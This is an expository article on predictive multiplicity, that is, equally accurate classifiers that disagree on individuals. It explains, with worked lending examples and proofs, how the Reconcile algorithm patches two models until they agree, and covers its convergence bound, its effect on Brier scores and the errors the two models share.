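# Reconciling two disagreeing classifiers: speed of convergence, effects on accuracy and the disagreement that remains

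## Why equally accurate models disagree, and how agreement is measured

Lenders and hospitals use statistical models to estimate the probability of an outcome for one person, such as a borrower defaulting or a patient having a blood clot. Two such models can have the same average error even though one gives a loan applicant a 0.7 probability of default and the other gives 0.4. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when several models for the same task are about equally accurate but give different predictions for many individuals. It is also called the Rashomon effect and, in industry, churn (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026, *Model Agreement via Anchoring*). In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) proposed treating such a disagreement as evidence that at least one of the models is wrong. Their Reconcile algorithm uses labelled data to correct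 the models repeatedly until they nearly agree.

Two equally accurate models can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. In an invented example, a quarter of a bank's applicants rent their home and are new in their job, and 85% of them default. Another quarter own their home and have held their job for years, and 25% of them default. The other half are split equally between renters in old jobs and owners in new ones, and 55% of each group default. (These rates are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.) Model A uses only housing, so its best predictions are a 0.7 probability of default for every renter and 0.4 for every owner. Model B uses only the job, and its best predictions are 0.7 for everyone in a new job and 0.4 for everyone in an old one. The two models have the same average error, but a renter in an old job gets 0.7 from A and 0.4 from B, and an owner in a new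 job gets the reverse. The models therefore differ by 0.3 for half of all applicants.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Different features are only one cause of disagreement. To test Reconcile, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, created disagreeing pairs of models in three ways: they fitted two types of model to the same data, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours (which predicts from the most similar past cases), one type to two separate sets of cases, and one type to two separate sets of features. Sometimes they found no pair with similar accuracy but very different predictions, so multiplicity is common but does not always occur.

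Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, divide the causes of disagreement into choices about the data and choices about the model, and they show what happens when a developer varies only the model. They created artificial data with half of the points in a region where the two labels were evenly mixed. No model can beat a coin flip there, so a representative set of good models ought to split about evenly on each point. But when they fitted 10,000 decision trees with varying settings to the same 8,000 points, the trees made similar predictions in the mixed region. Trees that were each trained on a fresh sample did split evenly, and 200 trees fitted to random resamples of the original data came close. Models that share a training set can therefore agree merely because they have all fitted the same chance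 patterns in it.

Chance in the training process is enough to make equally accurate models disagree. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained image classifiers on five kinds of medical image. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, all but two of 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best of their group. The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all give the same diagnosis ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

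The upper figure overstates how often two networks picked at random would disagree, because an image counts as unstable if even one of the 50 networks differs from the rest. When test data are scarce, networks can also count as "indistinguishable" despite large differences in accuracy, up to 16% in one breast ultrasound group. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a more useful rule of thumb from earlier work, that two independently trained networks from a well-calibrated set disagree on about as many cases as each gets wrong. Networks that make fewer errors therefore have less room to disagree. When a larger network raised accuracy on breast ultrasound by 4.4 percentage points, the share of stable images rose by 12.8 points.

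Roth and colleagues give a more general explanation. Developers usually search for the best model within a fixed class, such as shallow decision trees or neural networks of one design. Several models in that class can tie for the lowest error even though a better model exists outside it. At the invented bank, for example, each model uses either housing or job, but only a model that uses both can reproduce the four true default rates.

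### Individual probabilities and group averages

Waiting for the outcome will not show which number is right for the renter in the old job. The applicant will default or repay only once, and either result would be unsurprising under either number. An individual probability is the probability of an outcome for one particular case, which happens only once, so nobody can measure it directly. Roth and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with rain. Every day might have a one-half probability of rain, or God might have chosen at random, before time began, a set of days on which rain is certain and left the others certainly dry. Records of wet and dry days would look the same in both worlds.

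The obvious remedy is to look at similar people, but the estimate depends on which people count as similar. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within 12 months. The death rate among men of Sam's age differs from the rate among smokers of his age. Each added fact shrinks the set of people who match Sam, until only Sam is left. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and the bank has it too. Its applicant is a renter in an old job. Renters default at a rate of 70% and people in old jobs at a rate of 40%, and both rates are correct.

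*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) points out that outcomes in a sample give an estimate of a group's risk, which is the average of its members' individual risks, even though they cannot determine the risk of any one member. Suppose model A gives each of 1,000 past applicants a default risk of 0.7, model B gives each of them 0.4, and 550 of them defaulted. The observed rate is 0.55, with a standard error of about 0.016, so both models are clearly wrong about this group. With ten applicants instead of 1,000, the standard error would be about 0.16, and the observed rate would be very weak evidence against either model.

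### The basic quantities

In the table, f(x) is a model's prediction for case x, and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The illustrations use the invented bank.

| Term | Definition | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | The average of (f(x) − y)² over all cases; lower is better | A prediction of 0.7 for someone who defaults adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to the sum; models A and B both score 0.225 |
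| Tolerance (ε) | The gap between two predictions above which the models count as disagreeing on a case | At ε = 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 disagree, while 0.7 and 0.55 do not |
| Disagreement region | The set of cases with \|f₁(x) − f₂(x)\| > ε | Renters in old jobs and owners in new ones |
| Disagreement mass | The share of the population in the disagreement region | 0.5 |
| Target share (α) | The disagreement mass below which the procedure stops | At α = 0.05 the bank's models have far to go, since 0.5 is ten times as much |
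| Calibration | Among the cases to which a model gives probability p, the outcome occurs in a fraction p | Of 1,000 applicants to whom A gives 0.7, 700 default |
| Validation set | Labelled data, not used to train either model, on which the procedure computes its corrections | Of 10,000 past loans, 6,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for a final test |

The Brier score matters because no model can score lower than one that outputs the true probabilities, so a model that reliably scores higher than another cannot be the true one. At the bank, a model with the correct rate for each of the four kinds of applicant would score 0.2025, against 0.225 for A and B. A model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25, only 0.0475 more than the correct model. In their tests, Behzad and colleagues counted two models as comparable when their scores differed by no more than 0.05, which looks rather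 loose given that range.

Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds, since models A and B are both perfectly calibrated but differ by 0.3 on half of the applicants. Dawid describes a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who always announces 50% is calibrated there, and so is one who announces only 0% or 100% and is always right, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) splits the Brier score into a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how well the forecaster sorts cases into groups that share a forecast. The two rain forecasters differ only in refinement, so a calibration check alone cannot distinguish them.

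The user chooses the tolerance ε and the target share α. Behzad and colleagues set ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05. If the bank had chosen ε = 0.35, its two models would have had no disagreement region. Eaton and colleagues use no cut-off and measure disagreement as the average squared difference between the two predictions. For the bank's models, this is half of 0.3², or 0.045. Each measure bounds the other. If the disagreement mass is below α, the average squared difference is at most ε² + α, because a case adds at most ε² inside the tolerance and at most 1 outside it. The disagreement mass is at most the average squared difference divided by ε².

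### Three meanings of agreement

Two models can be said to agree on a case when their predictions lie within ε of each other. Reconcile is designed to produce this kind of agreement for all but a share α of the population. Requiring identical predictions would be stricter. For example, if one model predicts 0.55 and the other 0.70 for every person, they agree on everyone at ε = 0.2, even though their predictions are never identical.

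Whether two models lead to the same decision is a separate question from how close their probabilities are, because a decision usually depends on a cut-off. If the bank refuses everyone above 0.5, then 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite decisions, while 0.55 and 0.95 lead to the same one. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, found both patterns in real patients. They fitted five types of model to the records of 6,087 people with a suspected blood clot in the leg, where a common cut-off for a positive result is a probability of 0.02. For one patient, ordinary logistic regression gave 0.011 and a slightly modified version gave 0.028, a small difference that put the two results on opposite sides of the cut-off. For another patient, the models gave probabilities from 0.03 to 0.37, all above the cut-off.

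The wide spread partly reflects poor calibration, not just predictive multiplicity. The five models ranked patients by risk about equally well, but a model can rank patients well and still give inaccurate probabilities, and two of the five were poorly calibrated. One of those two produced the 0.03. The 0.011 and the 0.028 came from better-calibrated models, so the difference between them is better evidence of predictive multiplicity.

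For sets of more than two models, Frohnapfel and colleagues use a conflict ratio, which is the share of models on the minority side of the decision about one person. If three models in ten would refuse an applicant, the ratio is 0.3, and the highest possible ratio is 0.5. Ambiguity is the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level. The percentages that Lockfisch and colleagues report for medical images are in effect ambiguity with that level set at zero.

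Model disagreement also affects people through the decisions made about them. An applicant who learns that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan has some reason to question the refusal. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) calls this a "crisis of justifiability", a phrase it takes from Black and colleagues. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) starts from the same concern, that two models of nearly equal accuracy can imply different best actions for many people.

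### Where the idea of correcting models through disagreement came from

One root is Dawid's work on forecasting. He takes the forecaster's individual probabilities as given and asks which group frequencies they have to match, instead of deriving an individual's risk from group frequencies. A good weather forecaster's probabilities should match the frequency of rain overall, among all days with the same forecast, and on any subset of days that someone could pick out with the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. Dawid proved in the 1980s that if two forecasters pass every test of this last kind, their probabilities must converge as the days go by. The result holds only in the limit, and Roth and colleagues point out that two such forecasters may still differ a great deal on any finite stretch of data.

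Economists came to the subject by looking for ways to expose forecasters who know nothing. Such a forecaster can pass a calibration test by randomising the forecasts in the right way, and later work extended this result to every test that follows a single forecaster from one period to the next. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) showed that a test can avoid this problem by comparing two forecasters. The test uses periods in which they disagree, such as all those in which one puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% and the other at 30%. The actual frequency in those periods cannot match both forecasts. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass this test, and an uninformed rival fails it for all but a small set of possible true probabilities.

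Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative testing of experts*, independently found a test that identifies, within a fixed time, which of two forecasters is informed. The test multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to the outcomes that occurred, then compares the two products. If it rains two days in a row, a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.7 each day scores 0.49, and one who gave it 0.4 scores 0.16. Both tests identify the worse forecaster without correcting the forecasts.

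The fix came from research on fairness. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) shows that a lender can be perfectly calibrated on a disadvantaged community by assigning every member the community's average repayment rate, which hurts the members who would repay. To address this, the paper introduces multicalibration, which requires calibration on every group in a large collection of overlapping groups, and gives an algorithm that achieves it by correcting the predictions step by step. It also shows how to apply the method to an existing model without making that model less accurate.

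But someone has to specify the groups beforehand, and two multicalibrated models can still disagree about many individuals. Roth and colleagues defined the groups by where the models disagree. One group contains the cases where the first model's prediction is more than ε above the second's, and the other contains the cases where it is more than ε below.

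## One round of correction, step by step

Reconcile takes two models, a tolerance ε, a target share α and a validation set. It uses only the models' predictions and the recorded outcomes, so it works the same way for a simple regression and a deep network. Behzad and colleagues point out that neither model has to be accurate initially. Roth and colleagues present the procedure as a way to contest a model. Someone who thinks a lender's model is flawed builds a rival for the same task. If the two models agree on almost everyone, there is little to dispute, but if they disagree about many people, at least one model must fail a test on those people.

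As an example, suppose that ε = 0.2, α = 0.05 and 100 people fall into three groups.

| Group | People | Model 1 predicts | Model 2 predicts | Observed outcome rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 20 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| C | 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The predictions differ by 0.3 in groups A and B and are identical in C, so the disagreement region is A and B together, and the disagreement mass is 0.5. The 100 people here stand for a large population in which the rates are exact, because in a real sample of 20 people, chance alone could easily move the observed rate by ten percentage points. Roth and colleagues also first analyse the procedure as if every average were known, then deal with sampling error.

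### Splitting the disagreement region

Each round starts by splitting the disagreement region into two parts, according to which model gives the higher prediction. In the example, these parts are A and B.

Without the split, differences in opposite directions could cancel out. In the earlier example of the invented bank, they cancel completely. The housing model gives 0.7 to renters in old jobs and 0.4 to owners in new jobs, and the job model does the reverse. Averaged over both kinds of applicant, each model predicts 0.55, which is also the true default rate. A test on the whole region would detect no error in either model, even though they differ by 0.3 on every applicant. Among the renters alone, the average predictions are 0.7 and 0.4 and the default rate is 0.55, so both models are off by 0.15.

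### Why at least one model must be wrong

On each part, Reconcile computes model 1's average prediction, model 2's average prediction and the average outcome. Where model 1 is higher, it exceeds model 2 by more than ε in every case, so its average is also more than ε higher. The average outcome cannot be within ε/2 of both average predictions, so at least one of them is off by at least ε/2. The same reasoning applies where model 2 is higher.

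In group A, for instance, the two models' average predictions are 0.7 and 0.4, so no outcome rate could match both. If the rate were 0.4, model 2 would be right on average and model 1 would be off by 0.3. If it were 0.55, halfway between the two, both would be off by 0.15.

Roth and colleagues turn this into a lemma that also accounts for the size of the part. Let μ be the disagreement mass. One of the two parts must contain at least half of the region, so it makes up at least μ/2 of the population. On that part, one of the models misses the average outcome by at least ε/2. So for at least one model and one part,

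(share of the population in the part) × (average outcome − average prediction)² ≥ (μ/2) × (ε/2)² = με²/8.

In the example, με²/8 is 0.5 × 0.04 / 8 = 0.0025. The bound falls as the disagreement shrinks, reaching 0.00025 at a mass of 0.05, the smallest at which the procedure still runs another round.

Roth and colleagues say that such a gap "falsifies" the model, because a model that gave everyone's true probability would match the average outcome on every group. A clear mismatch on even one large group therefore proves that the model is wrong. This holds whatever individual probabilities are, even in a deterministic world where each is 0 or 1. But a match does not prove that the model is right, since the forecaster who always announced 50% was also well calibrated.

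The lemma multiplies the squared gap by the size of the part because a smaller part needs a bigger gap to provide equally strong evidence. The uncertainty in a part's average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. A gap of 0.1 across 40% of the population and a gap of 0.2 across 10% both score 0.004.

### Choosing and applying the patch

With two models and two parts, there are four possible corrections. Reconcile computes the score for each and picks the correction with the largest score, breaking ties arbitrarily. In the first round of the example, the scores are as follows.

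| Part | Share | Model | Average prediction | Average outcome | Gap | Share × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.0120 |
| A | 0.3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.0030 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.0005 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.35 | −0.25 | 0.0125 |

Model 2 on group B has the highest score, by a small margin. Group B is smaller than A, but model 2's gap there is large enough to outweigh the difference in size. The score equals how much the correction would lower that model's Brier score, so Reconcile always makes whichever of the four corrections lowers a model's Brier score the most.

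The correction is a patch, which adds one constant to the model's predictions for every case in the part and leaves all its other predictions alone. The constant, Δ, is the gap:

Δ = average outcome − average prediction.

For model 2 on group B, Δ = 0.35 − 0.6 = −0.25, and the prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.35.

The patch shifts every prediction in the part by the same amount, so the differences between those predictions remain. If model 2 had given half of group B a probability of 0.55 and the other half 0.65, the patch would have produced 0.30 and 0.40. The patch corrects the average prediction but adds no information about who within the part is at higher risk.

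*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* describes Reconcile as correcting one model to be similar to the other. This is imprecise, because the patch moves a model toward the observed outcome rate, regardless of the other model's prediction. Suppose 95% of group A had the outcome. Model 2, at 0.4, would be further off than model 1, at 0.7, so a patch would raise model 2 to 0.95, past model 1. The models would still differ by 0.25, and another round would raise model 1 to 0.95 as well.

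Reconcile rounds the gap Δ to a multiple of 1/m before applying it, where m is 2/(ε√α) rounded up to a whole number. With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, m is 45 and the steps are about 0.022 wide. The shift of −0.25 becomes −11/45, or about −0.244, so model 2 ends at 0.356 on group B instead of 0.35. Rounding limits how many different corrected models the procedure could produce, which matters for the proof that its results carry over to new cases. Roth and colleagues define the rounding only for numbers between 0 and 1, although a shift can be negative. The sensible reading, used here, is to round the size of the shift and keep its sign.

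A constant shift can also push a prediction outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a model predicts 0.3 for half of a part and 0.9 for the other half, and the outcome rate is 0.2. The average prediction is 0.6, so the patch subtracts 0.4 and the lower prediction becomes −0.1. The pseudocode in Behzad and colleagues' appendix clips such values to the nearest end of the range, here 0, a step the original pseudocode lacks. Clipping cannot increase the error, because every outcome is 0 or 1 and 0 is closer to both than −0.1 is. But after clipping, the average prediction no longer matches the outcome rate. The two halves end at 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25 instead of 0.2.

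### The example worked to the end

After the first round, the models' predictions for group B are 0.3 and about 0.35. That difference is within the tolerance, so B leaves the disagreement region and the disagreement mass falls from 0.5 to 0.3. This is still above the target share of 0.05, so Reconcile runs another round.

Only group A is left, and its scores are still 0.012 for model 1 and 0.003 for model 2. Reconcile therefore subtracts 0.2, which is exactly nine steps of the grid, from model 1's prediction, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5. The models now differ by 0.1 on group A. No case remains in the disagreement region, so the procedure stops.

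| Group | Outcome rate | Models 1 and 2 at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.4 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.35 | 0.3 and 0.35 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| Disagreement mass | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

(The table leaves out the rounding of the shift on group B.)

Each model's predictions were too high on one group, and each model has been corrected once. The models still give different predictions for half of the population, but these differences are all within the tolerance.

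The procedure stops without fixing some errors it has already measured. In both rounds it computed that model 2 was 0.1 too low on group A, but it left that prediction at 0.4. Model 1 likewise stays at 0.3 on group B, where the outcome rate is 0.35. Reconcile corrects one model at a time and stops as soon as the models agree closely enough. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen well before the models are accurate. With a stricter tolerance of ε = 0.05, the gap of 0.1 on group A would still count as a disagreement, and another round would raise model 2 to about 0.5.

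In real disagreement regions, predictions vary from person to person, so one patch may bring some members of a part within the tolerance, leave others outside it and push a few so far that the other model's prediction is now higher. Reconcile therefore recomputes both parts at the start of each round. It could also form finer groups, one for each pair of predicted values, which would require a different amount of data.

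### Using a corrected model on a new case

To use a corrected model on someone outside the validation set, the lender needs both original models and the list of patches, in order. Each entry records which model to change, which of the two has to be higher for the patch to apply, and the size of the shift. The example produces this list:

1. If model 2 is more than 0.2 above model 1, subtract 0.244 from model 2.
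2. If model 1 is now more than 0.2 above model 2, subtract 0.2 from model 1.

A new applicant with predictions of 0.65 and 0.35 does not meet the first condition but meets the second, so the predictions become 0.45 and 0.35. The lender can make this correction without knowing the applicant's outcome or whether the applicant resembles group A in any other respect. It has to keep running both models, even if it wants to use only one.

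A corrected model therefore need not belong to the class of models its developer started with. The bank's housing model uses housing alone, so it can make only two predictions, one for renters and one for owners. After a patch lowers its prediction for renters in old jobs, its prediction for a renter also depends on the job, because the condition for the patch involves the job model's prediction. Roth and colleagues consider leaving the original class essential, because it lets the method escape the ties that arise within a fixed class. Developers restrict the class partly to avoid overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the data. Reconcile lacks that safeguard and relies instead on a limit on the number of rounds.

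The conditions can also lead to very different corrected predictions for two applicants whose original predictions were nearly the same. Take two applicants to whom model 2 gives 0.35 and model 1 gives 0.54 and 0.56. The gap for the first applicant is 0.19, so no patch applies and model 1's prediction stays at 0.54. The gap for the second is 0.21, so the patch lowers model 1's prediction to 0.36. Model 1 originally rated the second applicant as very slightly riskier than the first, but after the correction it rates the second as much safer.

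*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* proposes a different version of the round. It picks the part with more cases, then the model with the higher Brier score on that part. It shifts that model toward a compromise between the observed outcome rate and the average prediction of all the original models. In the 100-person example, this version starts with group A, where model 1 does worse. If the outcome rate and the average prediction (0.55) had equal weight, model 1 would move from 0.7 to 0.525 instead of 0.5.

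This version also accepts a patch only if it lowers the model's Brier score on the part by some minimum amount. This test does little to prevent overfitting, because it uses the same validation cases that determined the shift. Moving a model's average all the way to the observed rate always lowers its error on those cases, even when the rate is a fluke. The test can still reject very small improvements and block shifts in which the pull towards the average prediction does more harm than good.

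### Errors that both models share

A patch changes a prediction only where the two models currently differ by more than ε, so once they agree on a case, neither prediction for it changes again. Behzad and colleagues note that Reconcile never modifies predictions on which the models agreed from the start, so all of the improvement comes from cases where they initially disagreed. If the outcome rate in group C had been 0.4 instead of 0.2, both models would have been wrong by 0.2 for half of the population, and the procedure would have run exactly as before.

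At the bank, two patches are enough to bring the models within 0.2 of each other on every applicant. But both models still give a 0.7 probability of default to renters in new jobs, 85% of whom default, and 0.4 to owners in old jobs, 25% of whom default. The bank could find both errors by comparing predictions with outcomes for these two groups in its validation data. Reconcile does not make that comparison, because it tests the models only where they disagree.

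The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues uses the same kind of patch and could catch such an error. It goes through a predefined list of groups and patches the model until its average prediction is close to the average outcome in each group. This property is called multiaccuracy, and it is weaker than multicalibration. If the bank's list included renters in new jobs, the algorithm would find that 0.7 is too low.

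Behzad and colleagues state that Reconcile's output is multiaccurate on the groups it patched, with scores (share × gap²) of at most αε². This claim is too strong if it is meant to cover both corrected models. In the 100-person example, αε² is 0.002. Model 1 meets this limit on A and B, but model 2 ends with a score of 0.003 on A because Reconcile applied the patch on A to model 1.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* also recognises that reconciliation leaves shared errors in place, and it adds a remedy called local patching. For each new case, the method finds the most similar validation cases. If a model's predictions for those cases are mostly too high or mostly too low, the method shifts the model's prediction for the new case to compensate. Because it adjusts each model separately, it can correct a mistake that every model makes.

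The evidence that local patching works is weak. The paper tested it on four datasets, measuring the average distance between a prediction and the outcomes of the 30 most similar validation cases. Compared with averaging the models, its version of reconciliation reduced this distance by 1% to 5%, and adding local patching increased the reduction to between 6% and 14%. But this measure favors extreme predictions. If 30% of the similar cases had the outcome, a correct prediction of 0.3 has an average distance of 0.42, while a wrong prediction of 0 has an average distance of only 0.30. A majority vote among the models, which involves no correction, did better on this measure than every other method on all four datasets. Adding local patching to reconciliation also made the final yes-or-no predictions less accurate on all four. The paper suggests that the five similar cases it used to compute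 each patch were probably too few.

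## Why the procedure must stop and why average error falls

Roth and colleagues track the Brier scores to prove that Reconcile must stop. Every patch lowers the score of the model it changes by at least a fixed amount, and a score cannot fall below zero, so only finitely many patches are possible. The proof is needed because a patch that settles one disagreement can create another by pushing a prediction past the other model's.

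### How much one patch lowers the error

Take one case in the part of the disagreement region that Reconcile has picked, with prediction f and outcome y. Its squared error is (f − y)². After a shift of s, it is (f + s − y)². The error therefore falls by

(f − y)² − (f + s − y)² = 2s(y − f) − s².

The average of y − f over the part is the gap Δ, so the average fall is 2sΔ − s². Leaving rounding aside, Reconcile sets s equal to Δ, which gives 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². Predictions outside the part stay as they were. Over the whole population, then,

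fall in Brier score = (share of the population in the part) × Δ².

The equality is exact, however much the predictions vary within the part. In the 100-person example, seven of the 20 people in group B have the outcome. When model 2 predicts 0.6 for all 20, their squared errors add up to 7 × 0.16 + 13 × 0.36 = 5.8. When it predicts 0.35, the sum is 7 × 0.4225 + 13 × 0.1225 = 4.55. Averaged over all 100 people, the difference of 1.25 is 0.0125, which equals 0.2 × 0.25².

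The same algebra covers shifts that miss the gap, since 2sΔ − s² equals Δ² − (Δ − s)². Missing the gap reduces the improvement only by the square of the miss, and any shift in the right direction lowers the error if it is less than twice the gap. The compromise shift in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* is therefore nearly as effective here, lowering model 1's Brier score on group A by 0.0118 instead of 0.012. If a patch clips predictions to the range from 0 to 1, *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* proves that the error falls by at least share × Δ², rather than by exactly that amount.

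Eaton and colleagues use a related identity that involves no patch. The Brier score of the average of two models equals the mean of their two scores, minus a quarter of the average squared difference between them. Two models close to the best possible score therefore cannot differ much. If neither is more than 0.001 above the best score, their average squared difference is at most 0.004, and they can differ by more than 0.2 on at most 10% of the population. If they differ by that much on a larger share, some other model must have lower error than at least one of them.

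### The three guarantees

Roth and colleagues' main theorem combines the patch identity with their lemma about disagreement. While the procedure runs, the disagreement mass is at least α. By the lemma, the best of the four possible corrections then has a score (share × gap²) of at least αε²/8, so an unrounded patch would lower a Brier score by at least that much. Rounding can reduce this improvement by up to half, leaving at least αε²/16.

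Let B₁ and B₂ be the starting Brier scores, and let T₁ and T₂ be the numbers of patches the two models receive. The theorem states that:

1. The total number of rounds, T₁ + T₂, is at most (B₁ + B₂) × 16/(αε²).
2. Model 1 ends with a Brier score of at most B₁ − T₁ × αε²/16, and model 2 with at most B₂ − T₂ × αε²/16.
3. The final disagreement mass is below α.

Adding up the falls in score from each patch gives the accuracy guarantee. Model 1's score cannot go below zero, so T₁ × αε²/16 cannot exceed B₁, and T₁ is at most 16B₁/(αε²). The same argument applies to model 2, and adding the two bounds gives the limit on rounds. This limit ensures that the procedure ends, and because it ends only when the mass is below α, the guarantee about disagreement follows.

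The limit does not depend on the number of cases, the number of features or the complexity of the models. Halving α doubles it, and halving ε quadruples it. At ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the factor 16/(αε²) is 8,000. A model that always predicts 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, so reconciling two models that are at least that good takes at most 4,000 rounds.

Each model's guaranteed improvement in accuracy is proportional to the number of patches it receives, so a model that receives none keeps its original score. Roth and colleagues describe the output as "strictly improved" models, which overstates the result when only one of the two has changed.

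They also show that the final models' average predictions for any group differ by at most ε + α/p, where p is the group's share of the population. With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.3 for a group that makes up half of the population and 0.7 for one that makes up a tenth. The bound is therefore nearly useless for small groups unless the user chooses a much smaller α.

### What rounding costs

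Each shift is rounded to a multiple of 1/m, so it can differ from the gap by up to 1/(2m). By the formula above, rounding raises the Brier score by at most 1/(4m²) compared with an unrounded shift, even if the part covers the whole population. The proof requires this increase to be at most αε²/16, so m must be at least 2/(ε√α). In the 100-person example, where m is 45, the increase is at most 0.000123, just under the permitted 0.000125.

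The 2023 text of Roth and colleagues gives the grid size as 2/√(αε), with ε under the root. That would make m equal to 20 in this example. The bound on the error added by rounding would then be 0.000625, more than the 0.00025 that the lemma guarantees, and the proof would fail. The pseudocode in Behzad and colleagues has ε outside the root, as the proof requires.

A slightly different argument shows that rounding matters much less than the theorem allows for. On whichever part Reconcile picks, it patches the model with the larger gap, which is at least ε/2. Rounding therefore removes at most a fraction 1/(mε)² of the unrounded patch's gain. With the correct grid this fraction is at most α/4, or 1.25% when α = 0.05, so the 16 in the theorem could be replaced by a number only slightly above 8. With the misprinted grid the fraction would be at most 6.25% at these settings. In the 100-person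 example, rounding takes about 0.000006 off the first patch's gain of 0.0125 and nothing off the second's.

### Why the limit is so loose

The models in the 100-person example start with Brier scores of 0.213 and 0.216, which sum to 0.429. The theorem therefore allows 0.429 × 8,000, or about 3,430 rounds, but the procedure used only two. Behzad and colleagues call the limit "extremely loose", and their classifiers needed between one and seven rounds on real data.

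One reason is that the proof assumes the smallest possible gain in every round.

| | Worst case in the proof | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population in the part | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Size of the gap | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Fall in Brier score before rounding | 0.00025 | 0.0125 | 0.012 |
| Fall in Brier score after rounding | 0.000125 | 0.0125 | 0.012 |

The actual rounds gained about 100 times the guaranteed minimum, which assumes the worst case. In that case, the disagreement region is barely larger than the target share and splits evenly into its two parts, the models' predictions are barely more than ε apart, and the outcome rate lies halfway between the predictions.

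That worst case also tends to end the run. Suppose one model gives everyone in a part 0.61, the other gives them 0.40, and the outcome rate is 0.505. Patching either model leaves a difference of 0.105, so the whole part drops out of the disagreement region. A run would come near the limit only if it made thousands of patches that each gained very little and still left most of the cases in dispute.

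The proof also allows for both Brier scores falling to zero, which would require perfect prediction of every outcome. In the example, both models give the same prediction to everyone in a group, and patches cannot change that. The best score such a model can reach is 0.2005, so the two models have only 0.0125 and 0.0155 of removable error, a total of 0.028. Using this total instead of 0.429 would cut the limit from about 3,430 rounds to 224.

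Behzad and colleagues point out that a similar argument shows why the multiaccuracy algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues must stop. That proof tracks the average squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities. Behzad and colleagues equate this distance with the Brier score, but the Brier score also includes the error that would remain if the predictions equalled the true probabilities. A limit based on the distance would be tighter, though a user with real data could not compute it because the true probabilities are unknown.

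### Disagreement can only shrink

Patches don't change predictions on cases where the models already agree, so these cases can never enter the disagreement region. The region after each round is therefore contained in the region before it.

Applying the patches cannot increase the disagreement mass on any data, because the condition for a patch involves only the two models' predictions. A lender could apply the list of patches to next year's applicants, or to applicants in another country, and the disagreement mass there would be no higher than for the original models. The guarantee that the mass ends below α applies only to the data on which the procedure ran.

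Agreement is weak evidence that the models are right, because the theorem holds for every set of labels, including wrong ones. If someone randomly shuffled the labels in the validation set, Reconcile would still stop with two models that agreed on all but a small share of cases. Their Brier scores would be lower than before on the shuffled labels but could easily be higher on the real ones.

The differences that remain can also grow. Suppose nobody in group A had the outcome. Reconcile would first lower model 1's prediction from 0.7 to 0, and the difference between the two models would grow from 0.3 to 0.4. In this case the next round would lower model 2's prediction as well. But if the models still disagree on a few cases when the procedure stops, they may be further apart on those cases than they were at the start.

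### What makes a run longer

A round can also leave the disagreement region the same size if the patch only moves cases from one side of the disagreement to the other.

Suppose model 1 predicts 0.9 for everyone in a part. Model 2 predicts 0.6 for half of them and 0.1 for the other half, and both of its predictions match the outcome rates. The overall outcome rate is 0.35, so Reconcile lowers model 1 by 0.55, to 0.35. Model 1 is now 0.25 below model 2 on the first half and 0.25 above it on the second. At ε = 0.2, every case is still in the disagreement region, but model 1's average squared error on the part has fallen by 0.55², or about 0.30. The two halves now count as separate parts, and Reconcile corrects model 1 on one and then the other, for a total of three rounds.

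The proof tracks error, measured as the sum of the two Brier scores, because this sum falls in every round, even when the disagreement mass stays level.

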